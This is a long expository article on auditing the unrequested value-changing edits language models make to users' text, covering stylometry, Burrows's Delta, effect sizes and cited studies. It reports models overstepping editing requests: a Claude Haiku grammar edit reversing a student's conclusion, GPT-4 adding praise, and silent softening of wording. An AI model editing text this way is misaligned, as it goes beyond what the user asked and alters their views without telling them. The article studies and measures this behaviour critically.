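# Using stylometric methods to audit unrequested normative edits by language models

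## Background: measuring what a model changes when it edits

People often ask a language model to correct the grammar or polish the prose of something they wrote, and sometimes the edited text argues something different. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2021 student essay about self-driving cars. The student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to revise the essay for grammar, a Claude Haiku model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed the word "perhaps" and added a clause to the conclusion about waiting until the country can use the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

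The student's sentence was grammatical. The edit reversed its comparison, so the stated reason now favours the cars, even though the main claim is still that America is not ready for them. The researchers ran each kind of edit with and without an expert's written feedback on the draft in the prompt, and the figure does not label which run produced this sentence. If the feedback was included, some of the added material may respond to it, but the reversed comparison is harder to explain that way.

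An unrequested normative edit is a change to what a text values, blames, recommends or treats as acceptable that the editing request did not ask for. Auditing a model for such edits requires comparing many texts before and after editing, and reading them all closely is slow. Stylometry, which measures writing style by counting features such as common words and sentence length, might automate part of this comparison. Linguists and computer scientists have several other methods that might also help.

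### How people use models to edit

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Writing accounted for about 28% of messages. Requests to edit or critique text the user had supplied made up 10.6% of all messages, more than any other kind of writing request, and translation added 4.5%. So in more than half of the writing messages, the model was working on existing text.

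The share may have fallen since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use, though by a smaller margin than before. But the number of users has grown. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number at more than 1 billion and still lists writing among the leading uses. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, writing comes up more often at work than outside it. The 2026 figures all exclude company accounts, so they probably understate how much editing people do with ChatGPT in offices.

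Editing requests vary widely in how much change they permit. The data dictionary that OpenAI publishes with its usage statistics gives as examples requests to proofread an article for grammatical mistakes, shorten a paragraph and improve an essay's flow. A grammar-only request covers only errors, while a request for minimal edits allows any necessary corrections but no other changes. "Improve this" leaves the model to decide what counts as better. "Rewrite this" allows new wording throughout, and a paraphrase uses new wording but keeps the original meaning. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classifies students' messages to ChatGPT, has a category close to paraphrase that covers recasting a passage in a different register (the variety of language suited to a situation), tone or length while preserving its meaning.

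Actual requests don't always fit these definitions. One student in that collection asked ChatGPT to "reword" a passage by adding what $11,000 had paid for, which called for new facts. Another wanted a new version of a phrase about the flaws of human beings and their inherent turn to war. It is hard to find a synonym for "flaws" that doesn't make the value judgement harsher or milder, so even an attempt at a faithful rewording is likely to change it.

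People also mix editing with other kinds of help. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, logged what 77 college students asked ChatGPT while writing an argumentative essay. Some used it to develop ideas, some to edit, some to write the essay for them, and some combined these uses. An auditor using real logs has to separate the editing requests from the rest. When a student asked for an entire essay, there is no earlier text whose values the model could have altered.

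*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) collects 12,298 requests from WildChat, a public set of logged ChatGPT conversations, and separates those that bring in new information from those that do not. A request to shorten, correct or translate a text brings in nothing new, but a request to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session does. Kikuta's reported success rates for predicting each kind of request, and both together, imply that roughly three quarters of the test requests brought in nothing new. If the answer to one of these contains a new judgement, the user did not supply it in the request.

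That proportion warrants caution for two reasons. People most often asked for edits to code, which seldom contains praise or blame. The requests also concerned drafts that the model had written itself. Changes to those drafts may matter to the user, but they are weak evidence of how a model changes a person's own words, so an audit of that question needs originals that people wrote.

The exact wording of a request also matters when interpreting the research. Abdulhai and colleagues describe one of their conditions as minimal edits, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which permits far more than a light correction. Their grammar prompt matches its label. The choice of verb may matter less when both requests are loose. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, tested "improve" and plain "rewrite" on three models and found that all three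 shifted 13 markers of style in the same direction under either wording. Both requests allow changes anywhere in the text, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks a model to fix only the commas.

### The edit pair

The unit of analysis is the edit pair: an original text and the version that a model or a person returned after a request to edit it. Call the original A and the edited version B. For any feature that a program can count or score, the auditor measures A, measures B and subtracts:

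change = score(B) − score(A)

Essays differ in topic, in the writer's habits and in how strongly the writer feels, and all of these affect the counts. Subtracting the original's counts from the edited version's removes much of this variation, because each edited essay is compared with its own original.

A small invented example shows how much it helps to compare each essay with its own edited version. Suppose five essays use hedging words such as "perhaps" at rates of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 per thousand words, and their edited versions, in the same order, at 1, 4, 6, 10 and 12. The average falls from 8.0 to 6.6. That fall of 1.4 looks like noise compared with the standard deviation of the original rates (roughly, their typical distance from the average), which is about 4.7. But the rate fell in every essay, by either 1 or 2, and the standard deviation of those five changes is only about 0.55.

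An audit therefore differs from AI detection. A detector takes a single text of unknown origin and estimates whether a machine wrote it. The auditor already knows where B came from and wants to know what the model changed when it edited A. Answering one question does not answer the other. A model can smooth a text until any detector would flag it while leaving every opinion in place, or it can change an opinion by swapping two nouns in a sentence that still reads like a student's, as in the essay on self-driving cars.

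For each pair of original and edited texts, the auditor needs the full prompt, including any feedback or notes that came with the text, to tell whether a change was requested. Chat models also tend to add remarks to the user before or after the edited text, and a program that counts those remarks as part of the text will report changes that the model didn't make to it. Kikuta addressed this by keeping only cases in which the extracted text differed by no more than 10% from the whole reply.

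An auditor can't tell from pairing alone whether a change is unusual, because human editors also drop hedges and replace informal words. The auditor also needs a human-edit baseline, meaning the changes people make to the same texts under the same request. The self-driving-car essays include something close to this, because the 86 students revised their own drafts after reading the expert feedback, before ChatGPT existed. These revisions are only a rough baseline for a grammar-only request, since the students were also free to change their arguments.

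### Counts, scores and judges

The simplest measurement is a word count, which an auditor nearly always converts into a rate:

rate = (occurrences ÷ total words) × 1,000

Converting counts to rates per thousand words matters because editing changes length. If "should" appears 4 times in an 800-word draft and 5 times in a 1,250-word revision, the count has risen while the rate has fallen from 5 to 4 per thousand. The better measure depends on the question. The count is more useful for checking whether the model added a recommendation, followed by a reading of the sentence where the new "should" appears.

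Rates for different words are hard to compare directly, since "the" is so much commoner than "perhaps". A z-score puts them on one scale by expressing a value as a number of standard deviations above or below an average:

z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that in a reference collection of essays, "the" averages 60 uses per thousand words with a standard deviation of 8, and "perhaps" averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Cutting "the" from 60 to 56 moves its z-score from 0 to −0.5, while cutting "perhaps" from 1.5 to 0.5 moves its z-score from 0 to −2. The second edit removes fewer words per thousand but makes the text much more unusual. The z-scores for the original and edited texts must use the same reference average and standard deviation, or the change in z-score will partly reflect the different reference values.

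Counting treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated. A text embedding is an attempt to get round this. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network assigns to a text after training designed to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

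cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For the toy embeddings a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2), the products of matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and |a| and |b| are both 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

Embeddings detect broad changes in content better than they detect a reversal. An edit that reverses one "outweigh" clause leaves an essay's topic, examples and nearly all its vocabulary in place, so the embedding may hardly move. The shift does vary with how much freedom the prompt gives. On one of the embeddings that Abdulhai and colleagues used, adding expert feedback to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift for two of the models, from 0.012 and 0.013 to 0.033 and 0.042. It would therefore help to know whether the sentence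 about perks and cons came from a run with feedback.

A trained classifier is built to detect a specific property rather than general similarity. Its developers collect texts, have people label them (as offensive or inoffensive, for instance) and train a program to predict the labels of new texts. The output is commonly a number between 0 and 1. An auditor runs the classifier on A and B and compares the two scores. This assumes that what the classifier learned from the labelled texts also applies to A and B.

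The last tool, a model judge, is a language model that receives a text with written instructions and returns a label or a score. It needs no training set of its own. OpenAI used a judge to get the figure of 10.6% for editing requests, giving the model a list of two dozen categories with examples and telling it to assign each message to a single category. Judges are cheap and flexible, and they can answer questions that no word list covers, such as whether two paragraphs recommend the same thing.

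Researchers often begin checking a model judge's reliability by asking it the same question more than once. Kikuta had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide three times whether a predicted edit request matched the real one, and used the majority vote. All three votes agreed on 96.3% of the samples. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent but much weaker evidence that it is accurate, since a model that misreads a sentence will probably misread it the same way each time. Accuracy can only be checked by comparing the judge's answers with careful human labels.

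Auditors can combine these tools into four broad methods:

- Stylometry measures how a text is written, through features such as sentence length, punctuation and function words (grammatical words like "the", "of" and "but").
- Register analysis measures how far a text has the linguistic features typical of a situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose.
- Lexical-shift statistics measure how far word frequencies differ between two sets of texts, and which words account for the difference.
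- Classifier scoring measures a property that people have labelled in other texts, such as offensiveness, moral content or support for a position.

The student's sentence about self-driving cars is a hard case for methods that count words. A stylometric count of function words would show no change in the reversed clause, because the same function words appear in the same order before and after the edit. A register analysis that tallies hedges would detect the missing "perhaps". A table of word frequencies would show "perks" and "cons" replaced by "benefits" and "drawbacks", which looks like a harmless move towards formal vocabulary, but it would not show that the advantages and disadvantages had changed places. A stance classifier or a model judge can take word order into account, but an auditor would have to test it on sentences like this one before trusting it to detect the reversal.

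## What counts as an unrequested normative edit

The student's sentence about perks and cons is easy to judge because nobody who asks for a grammar check expects the model to reverse a comparison. Most edits are harder to judge. If a model changes "stubborn" to "determined", or "must" to "should", readers may disagree about whether the text now expresses different values and whether the writer wanted the change. An auditor has to settle these two questions separately. If a user asks a model to "make this kinder" and it softens a criticism, the edit is normative but requested. A model might also add a semicolon the user didn't want, which goes beyond the request without changing the values the text expresses.

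### What makes a change normative

Philosophers call words such as "good", "wrong" and "ought" thin terms because they evaluate and do little else. Thick terms, such as "brave", "lazy" and "meddle", describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a landlord "cruel" reports that he caused suffering and either wanted it or didn't care, and also condemns him. Much of the evaluation in ordinary prose comes from thick terms rather than explicit verdicts, so a model can alter a text's values just by swapping near-synonyms. Changing "stubborn" to "determined", for example, turns criticism of a person who won't give up into praise.

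Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the description in a thick term such as "cruel" from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought a speaker could describe a landlord's conduct in neutral words and then add or withhold the condemnation, which would in principle let a model neutralise a thick word without losing information. John McDowell doubted this, because someone who doesn't understand why people condemn cruelty might not know which new cases to call cruel. If he is right, replacing "cruel" will usually change what the sentence reports as well as the judgement it expresses. An auditor doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, but should allow for the possibility that one substitution changes both a fact and a value, and record both changes.

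Four edits of an invented sentence show how normative edits differ from other kinds of edits. The original is "The landlord evicted three families in January, which was cruel."

- A change of fact: "The landlord evicted two families in January, which was cruel."
- A change of tone: "The landlord evicted three families in January, and that was just cruel."
- A change of fluency: "In January, the landlord cruelly evicted three families."
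- A normative change: "The landlord evicted three families in January, which was unfortunate."

The last version still regrets the evictions but no longer blames the landlord for them.

An edit can be normative without changing any evaluative words. Suppose the original had said that the landlord evicted the families after they reported mould. Deleting "after they reported mould" removes a fact, but it also removes the suggestion of revenge, and with it much of the reason to blame him. A useful test is whether a reader who trusts the text would praise, blame or recommend something different after the edit. If the reader would only believe something different about what happened, the change is factual.

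### Three standards for "unrequested"

The simplest standard is to take the request literally, so that a change is unrequested if the prompt doesn't ask for it. An auditor can apply this without guessing what the writer had in mind, and it gives a clear answer when the request is to correct grammar. But people seldom spell out what they want. If the prompt is "improve this", nearly any change counts as requested, even one that reverses a comparison. The standard can also be too strict. If a writer leaves the "not" out of "We should not accept the offer" and asks for a spelling check, restoring it goes beyond the request, but the writer would be grateful.

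*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its models, says that they should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, a user who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. This judgement depends on what people usually mean by "flow", which the prompt doesn't state.

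A second standard is whether the author would endorse the change on seeing it. This handles the missing "not" correctly and leaves the decision with the author. But the author approves the change after reading the edited version, and may do so because the prose is smoother or the new argument is persuasive. The author may also not notice what has changed.

A user study by Abdulhai and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that writers who are satisfied with a text approve of every edit in it. The study asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The study bears only indirectly on editing, because these participants had the model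 generate much of their text, and being satisfied with an essay is different from approving each sentence in it. Still, a general question about satisfaction would have missed the loss of voice these participants reported. An auditor who can reach the writers would do better to show them both versions of a single sentence, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which one says what they meant.

The third standard is what a human editor would have done with the same text and request. It uses the human-edit baseline and needs no access to the author. Abdulhai and colleagues favour a variant in which the author is the editor. They think a model should produce roughly what the author would have produced with enough time and effort.

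An objection to judging a model's edits against human edits is that human editors have values too. A newspaper editor may replace one label for a group with another because house style requires it. A model that makes the same swap would then look normal, even though the writer requested neither change. Editors also differ, so a single human edit is only one of many acceptable ones.

Invented numbers show what the baseline can contribute. Suppose 200 texts each contain one "must", and the request is to correct the grammar. A model softens the word in 36 texts (18%) and a human editor softens it in 10 (5%):

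excess = model rate − human rate = 18% − 5% = 13 percentage points

If a second editor works on the same texts and softens only 2 of the 10 uses of "must" that the first one softened, the first editor's changes look like personal taste rather than something the texts needed. The excess shows that the model softens "must" more often than people do. It doesn't show which of the 36 changes were unrequested, or that the human's 10 were justified.

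A workable definition can use all three standards. A change is unrequested if it falls outside what people ordinarily mean by such a request. Auditors can decide clear cases from the wording of the prompt and use the human-edit baseline as evidence of ordinary meaning in the rest. If the author is available and the auditor asks fairly, the author's answer should override the baseline. Other auditors could reasonably rank the standards differently and would get different counts from the same edits, so an audit should state its ranking before it reports totals.

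### Six test pairs

The six pairs below show different ways an edit can change a text's values, and include one edit that doesn't. The first pair comes from the self-driving-car essays. The other five are constructed, and the request in each is "Correct the grammar."

| Pair | Original | Edited version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Real, from Abdulhai and colleagues | "…the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready…" | "…the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready…" | Reverses a comparison and drops a hedge |
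| (b) Constructed | "The clinic treats illegal immigrants for free." | "The clinic treats undocumented immigrants for free." | Replaces a contested group label |
| (c) Constructed | "Schools must publish their exclusion figures." | "Schools may wish to publish their exclusion figures." | Turns a duty into a suggestion |
| (d) Constructed | "The curfew has failed, and the council should end it." | "The curfew has failed, and the council should end it. However, it is important to consider both sides of this issue." | Adds a call for balance |
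| (e) Constructed | "The manager ignored three warnings, and the tank leaked." | "Three warnings were ignored, and the tank leaked." | Removes the person to blame |
| (f) Constructed | "We can't support the plan, and it's too late to fix it." | "We cannot support the plan, and it is too late to fix it." | Expands contractions only |

Pairs (b) to (e) are planted edits, which are value changes of a known kind that an auditor inserts to test whether a method finds them. Pair (f) is a control edit, which leaves the values unchanged. The text becomes more formal, but the writers still refuse to support the plan, and for the same reason. If a method reports a value change in this pair, it has raised a false alarm.

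Pair (b) is the most open to dispute. Both labels are thick, but "illegal" refers to a breach of the law and tends to be used to condemn, while "undocumented" refers to missing papers and tends not to be. People who prefer one label often hear the other as slanted, so an auditor can't call either neutral without taking a side. The auditor can still record that the label changed and in which direction. Human editors will probably disagree about this pair too, because publications have different rules about it, so the human-edit baseline will depend on which editors the auditor hires.

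In pair (c), some softening would be fair if the user had asked for a more polite version, although a writer can be polite about a duty without making it optional. Pair (d) keeps every word of the original, including the writer's recommendation, but adds a sentence that gives the reader a reason to delay acting on it.

Pair (e) changes a fact and a value together. The edited sentence is true if the original was, but it no longer tells the reader who ignored the warnings. If readers knew from the previous sentence that the manager had received them, most would still blame the manager, and the edit would matter much less. An auditor therefore has to read the surrounding text before deciding how serious an agentless passive is.

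### When the user asks for neutrality

Sometimes a user asks for a normative edit, and the model makes others as well. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, contributors should prefer nonjudgmental language and not present opinions as facts, so an editor who enforces it removes evaluations on purpose. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could make such edits. They used a public collection of edit pairs from Wikipedia's revision history between 2004 and 2019, each containing a passage that an editor judged biased and that editor's neutral rewrite.

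The first experiment tested how well three models could label passages as biased or neutral. The sample had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. In the detailed results, the best combination of model and prompt was 63% accurate (64% in the paper's summary), and the average was 58%. Pasting Wikipedia's policy into the prompt made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many passages biased, and Mistral-Medium called too few. All three models are several generations old, so these accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

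In one of the errors, a passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and models marked the passage as biased, although the judgement was the advertisement's. An audit method that counts "hypocrite" as the writer's opinion would make the same mistake. If an edit removed the word, the method would report a change in the writer's values, when the edit had made the text less accurate about what the advertisement said.

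In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four different prompts. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words it removed with the words the Wikipedia editor had removed, leaving out very common words:

recall = words both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words both removed ÷ words the model removed

Suppose an editor removes "sadly" and "brilliant", and a model removes those two words and three others. Recall is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%, and precision is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. In the experiment, recall averaged 79% and precision 37%. GPT-4 changed most of the words the editors had changed, but it changed about 14 words per passage, compared with about 4 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped a little. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, this instruction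 raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

Many of the extra changes were adjustments to grammar and style, and the measure also penalises any good rewrite that differs from the Wikipedia editor's, so low precision doesn't show that most of the extra changes were normative. The measure also misses some normative changes, because it counts only the words a model removes. In one passage, the editor had deleted "noted" from a description of a photographer. One of GPT-4's versions replaced the word with the claim that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Removing "noted" counts as correct, and the new praise doesn't lower the score.

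In another passage, the writer regretted that people in Java rarely use a certain language, partly because they think it is outdated. The human editor removed only the word "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also replaced the speakers' reason with a reference to "changes in linguistic preferences". The request for neutrality covered the writer's regret, but much less clearly covered the speakers' low opinion of their language, which the writer was reporting.

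The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 crowdworkers in the United States without saying who had written which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the extra polishing may have influenced these choices. GPT-4 made more changes than Wikipedia's editors typically do, but the crowdworkers, who are closer to Wikipedia's readers, preferred its versions. An audit that relied on readers' ratings would have missed the excess changes, so those ratings can't replace comparing the edits with the request.

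### What developers say their models should do

Developers' published rules provide another standard, and a developer can hardly call it unfair to be judged by its own rules. Askell and colleagues say that a model fixing one bug in a program should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. They also say that people generally see moralizing as disrespectful. These examples concern code and advice, but they apply fairly naturally to prose. A model that finds a claim in an essay objectionable could say so in a note to the user and leave the claim unchanged.

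OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats editing as a safety issue. It allows a model to translate, paraphrase or correct the grammar of sensitive text that a user supplies, even where the model would not write such text unprompted, because the user already has the material and correcting its grammar adds little risk. The model should, however, output only material drawn from the user's input. Read strictly, this rule would exclude the call for balance added in pair (d), but it is meant to stop a model from adding harmful content, and a call for balance is hardly harmful.

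Two of OpenAI's broader principles are more relevant. Under the first, a model must not take on goals of its own, such as acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Under the second, it should not avoid or censor topics in a way that would shut some viewpoints out of public life if repeated at scale. The document's examples of moral enforcement are whistleblowing and vigilantism, so the first principle applies only weakly to a softened adjective. The second fits better, since a small change to one essay could have a large effect if a model made it in millions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision of the rules, but none of the changes they list concerns editing a user's text.

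Both companies say their models don't always follow these documents. The Claude model that reversed the student's comparison was released before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution, so that edit isn't evidence of how well models trained on the constitution follow it.

### Slurs and hostile language

There is evidence that models soften offensive language when they rewrite a text. People disagree about whether this helps the writer.

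One argument for calling unrequested softening a service is that writers probably want it. Someone writing in a second language may not know that a word is a slur, and an employee who asks a model to "fix this before I send it" may well want a furious email made calmer. Softening can also protect third parties, since a slur insults people who have no say in the edit. OpenAI tells models to consider the plausible unstated goals of both users and third parties, and a human editor would often raise the matter without being asked.

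However, hostile words are sometimes essential to a text. Suppose a tenant asks a model to proofread a complaint that quotes what a neighbour shouted at her. If the model replaces the slur with "an offensive remark", the housing officer can no longer tell how serious the abuse was, and the tenant has lost evidence. Novelists, historians and researchers who study hate speech have similar reasons to keep the exact words, and members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves with a different meaning. Angry wording can also reflect a considered judgement, since a protester who calls a policy "vicious" may have thought about "harmful" and rejected it.

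OpenAI's rules give reasons both to remove a slur from a user's text and to keep it. They forbid a model to generate slurs against protected groups, except in critical, analytical or educational contexts, but they also permit it to correct sensitive text, which suggests leaving the user's own words in place. A worked example in the document suggests how a model could handle this, although it concerns a request to write something new. A user wants an advertisement for a roommate that excludes white people. In the recommended reply, the model says openly that it can't include the racial exclusion and offers a draft without it.

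Telling the writer about the change resolves much of the disagreement about softening. The second-language writer needs to learn that the word is a slur, and a note would teach that better than a silent replacement. If they know what the model changed, the angry employee can accept a calmer draft and the tenant can put the quotation back. Under a grammar-only request, replacing a hostile word with a milder one is still an unrequested normative edit, even when the result is kinder, but disclosing it leaves the writer in control. An auditor should therefore record whether the model kept the hostile wording, changed it with a note, or changed it silently. The auditor should also keep the model's remarks to the user, since they show whether a change was disclosed.

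## Stylometric distance between original and edited text

Stylometry began with disputes over who wrote a text. Historians long disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote some of the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the United States constitution. Both men defended the constitution, so the essays' arguments couldn't identify the author. Argamon and Levitan, in *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution*, trace the use of function words to the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace, who suggested that a small number of very frequent words could indicate an author's style. Hamilton, for instance, used "upon" much more often than Madison did.

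Authorship scholars look for habits that a writer doesn't control. Craig writes in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies* that they avoid features readers can perceive and prefer those where they can rule out imitation or deliberate variation. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives a similar reason for counting frequent words: they carry little or no meaning, and authors use them unconsciously.

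This choice makes the method weak at detecting changes in values. A good authorship feature should stay the same when a writer changes subject or opinion, so it would still have identified Hamilton if he had turned against the constitution. An auditor needs features that change when the opinion does. Some function words, such as "not", "must" and "should", can carry a judgement, but they are a small minority of the words that stylometry counts.

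### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed the best-known measure of stylistic distance, Delta, in 2002. It starts from the rates of the most frequent words in a collection of texts. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) gives the original number as 150 words, and later studies have mostly used between 50 and 500. The researcher turns each rate into a z-score, finds the difference between the two texts' z-scores for each word, ignores the sign, and averages over all n words:

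Delta(A, B) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

In an authorship dispute, A is the disputed text and B is a candidate's known writing. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. When Delta is used for an audit, A and B are the original and edited texts, and it measures how much the edit changed the style.

The example below uses invented counts for four words. The original has 1,000 words, so its counts are also its rates per thousand. The edited version has 750 words.

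| Word | Count in original | Count in edited version | Edited rate per 1,000 | Reference average (standard deviation) | z before | z after | Difference, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 48 | 64 | 60 (8) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 30 | 18 | 24 | 28 (5) | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| but | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 (2) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| I | 15 | 9 | 12 | 10 (10) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

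Delta = (0.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 1.0

On average, then, each word's rate changed by one standard deviation. Although "and" lost more uses per thousand words, "but" accounts for half the total because its rate varies less among the reference texts. The reference averages cancel out in the subtraction, so the reference collection affects the result only through its standard deviations.

In *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) used novels to test the effect of the z-scores and found that without them, words outside the hundred most frequent hardly affected the distances. (They define Delta as a sum rather than an average, which does not change the ranking when the word list is fixed.) They also noted that nobody had a clear theory of why Delta works so well.

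Delta dilutes single changes, which is a serious drawback for finding normative edits. Suppose a model replaces one "must" with "may" in an 800-word essay. The rate of each word changes by 1.25 per thousand. If both words have a standard deviation of 1 per thousand, they add 2.5 to the sum, and dividing by 150 words gives a Delta of about 0.017. A general polish that moved every word by only a tenth of a standard deviation would give 0.1, about six times as much. Delta dilutes single changes because it is meant for attributing authorship. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the useful information about an author lies in the pattern of deviations across the frequent words, rather than in the deviation of particular words.

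The test pairs from the previous section show the same weakness. Neither replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" nor reversing the comparison between perks and cons changes the count of any function word. The control edit, which expands "it's" to "it is", does change the counts of frequent words, so Delta would assign this harmless edit a larger distance than those two normative ones. Delta also ignores direction, so changing "may" to "must" produces the same distance as the reverse change.

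*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) presents a newer variant that breaks each distance down into the contributions of individual words, so a researcher can find and read the passages responsible. An auditor could use this to find where a model softened a "must", provided "must" is on the list of words being compared.

Delta is more useful for judging whether a change was unrequested than whether it was normative. Suppose human editors who correct the grammar of a set of essays produce an average Delta of 0.1, and a model given the same request produces 0.4. The model has probably rewritten far more than it was asked to, and someone should read its edits.

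### Paired and pooled effect sizes

An auditor with hundreds of edit pairs also needs to summarise how far a feature moved across all of them. Researchers usually divide the average change by a standard deviation, but they have two standard deviations to choose from:

paired effect = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

pooled effect = average change ÷ standard deviation of the scores

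The usual denominator for the pooled effect is √((s_A² + s_B²) ÷ 2), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the original and edited scores.

In the five invented essays from the background section, hedging rates fell by an average of 1.4 per thousand words. The standard deviation of the changes is about 0.55, while the pooled standard deviation of the scores is about 4.60, so the choice between them matters a lot.

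paired effect = −1.4 ÷ 0.55 ≈ −2.6

pooled effect = −1.4 ÷ 4.60 ≈ −0.3

For the same edits, the paired effect size is more than eight times the pooled one. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By that rule, the paired figure would make the loss of hedging seem enormous, although it amounts to about one word in an 800-word essay.

The gap depends on how closely the edited scores follow the original ones. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, then:

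paired effect = pooled effect ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

At a correlation of 0.5, the two effects are equal. At 0.98, which is plausible when a model makes light edits, the paired effect is five times as large. If the edit lowered every score by exactly the same amount, the changes would have no spread and the paired effect would be infinite, even if that amount were small.

Both calculations are valid. A large paired effect is good evidence that the model makes the change consistently. The pooled effect compares the size of the change with ordinary differences between writers, which usually matters more when judging harm. An audit should report both, along with the average change in plain units such as hedges per thousand words.

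### A corpus of 273,420 edited texts

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) is the largest stylometric comparison of edit pairs. It uses 1,000 human-written documents, drawn equally from Wikipedia, WikiHow, research abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Three open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS 120B) edited every document under 31 prompts. Each prompt had three versions, which asked the model to change about 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. This produced 279,000 edited texts. The researchers set aside the edited versions of 20 documents to train and test classifiers, leaving 273,420 texts for analysis.

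The corpus contains many edits but far fewer originals, since each of the remaining 980 documents appears 279 times. It is therefore stronger evidence about differences between prompts and models than about the range of human writing.

The prompts also limit what an auditor can learn about unrequested changes. Only one of the 31 is a request to correct spelling, grammar or punctuation, and even that one came with a target for how much text to change. Others are requests to make a text nicer, raise its emotional stakes or make it more persuasive, so any change in values may have been requested.

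Shan and colleagues measured how much each text had changed with an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "illegal" to "undocumented" in the seven-word sentence about the clinic gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. Most of the edited texts were heavily rewritten. More than half had ratios between 60% and 80%, and only about 2% had ratios of 20% or less.

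The researchers computed 14 features for each text. Six cover length and vocabulary: the number of words and sentences, average sentence length, the share of long words, lexical diversity, and lexical density. Three are the percentages of vowels, consonants, and punctuation marks. The rest are the depth of the grammatical structure, two readability formulas, entropy, and burstiness, which measures how unevenly a text uses its words.

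Three of these matter most for the results:

- lexical diversity = different words ÷ total words
- lexical density = content words ÷ total words
- entropy = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the share of the text taken up by the word w

"The landlord cheated the tenant" has five words, four of them distinct, so its lexical diversity is 0.8. Three are content words, so its lexical density is 0.6. Its entropy is about 1.92, and would be higher if "the" didn't appear twice. "The tenant cheated the landlord" has the same values for all 14 features, although the blame has moved from the landlord to the tenant.

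Shan and colleagues report paired effects, using the first of the two formulas above. Across all edits, lexical diversity rose slightly (+0.24), entropy fell slightly (−0.28), and lexical density fell sharply (−3.10). Text that models write from scratch differs, with both diversity and entropy well above the human average. The researchers conclude that editing isn't simply a weaker form of generation.

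The reported effect of −3.10 on lexical density is hard to accept, because the paper's own breakdown by type of edit contradicts it. Across eight categories, such as grammar, paraphrasing and concision, the effect is −0.01 for grammar and between +0.17 and +0.45 for the other seven. An effect has the same sign as the average change, whichever standard deviation it uses, so the overall effect can't be strongly negative when the average is positive in seven categories and almost zero in the eighth. The breakdown by type of document is mixed, from −0.56 for Wikipedia to +1.04 for Reddit answers. The paper doesn't reconcile these results, and other studies also disagree about whether model edits add or remove function words, so an auditor shouldn't treat −3.10 as established.

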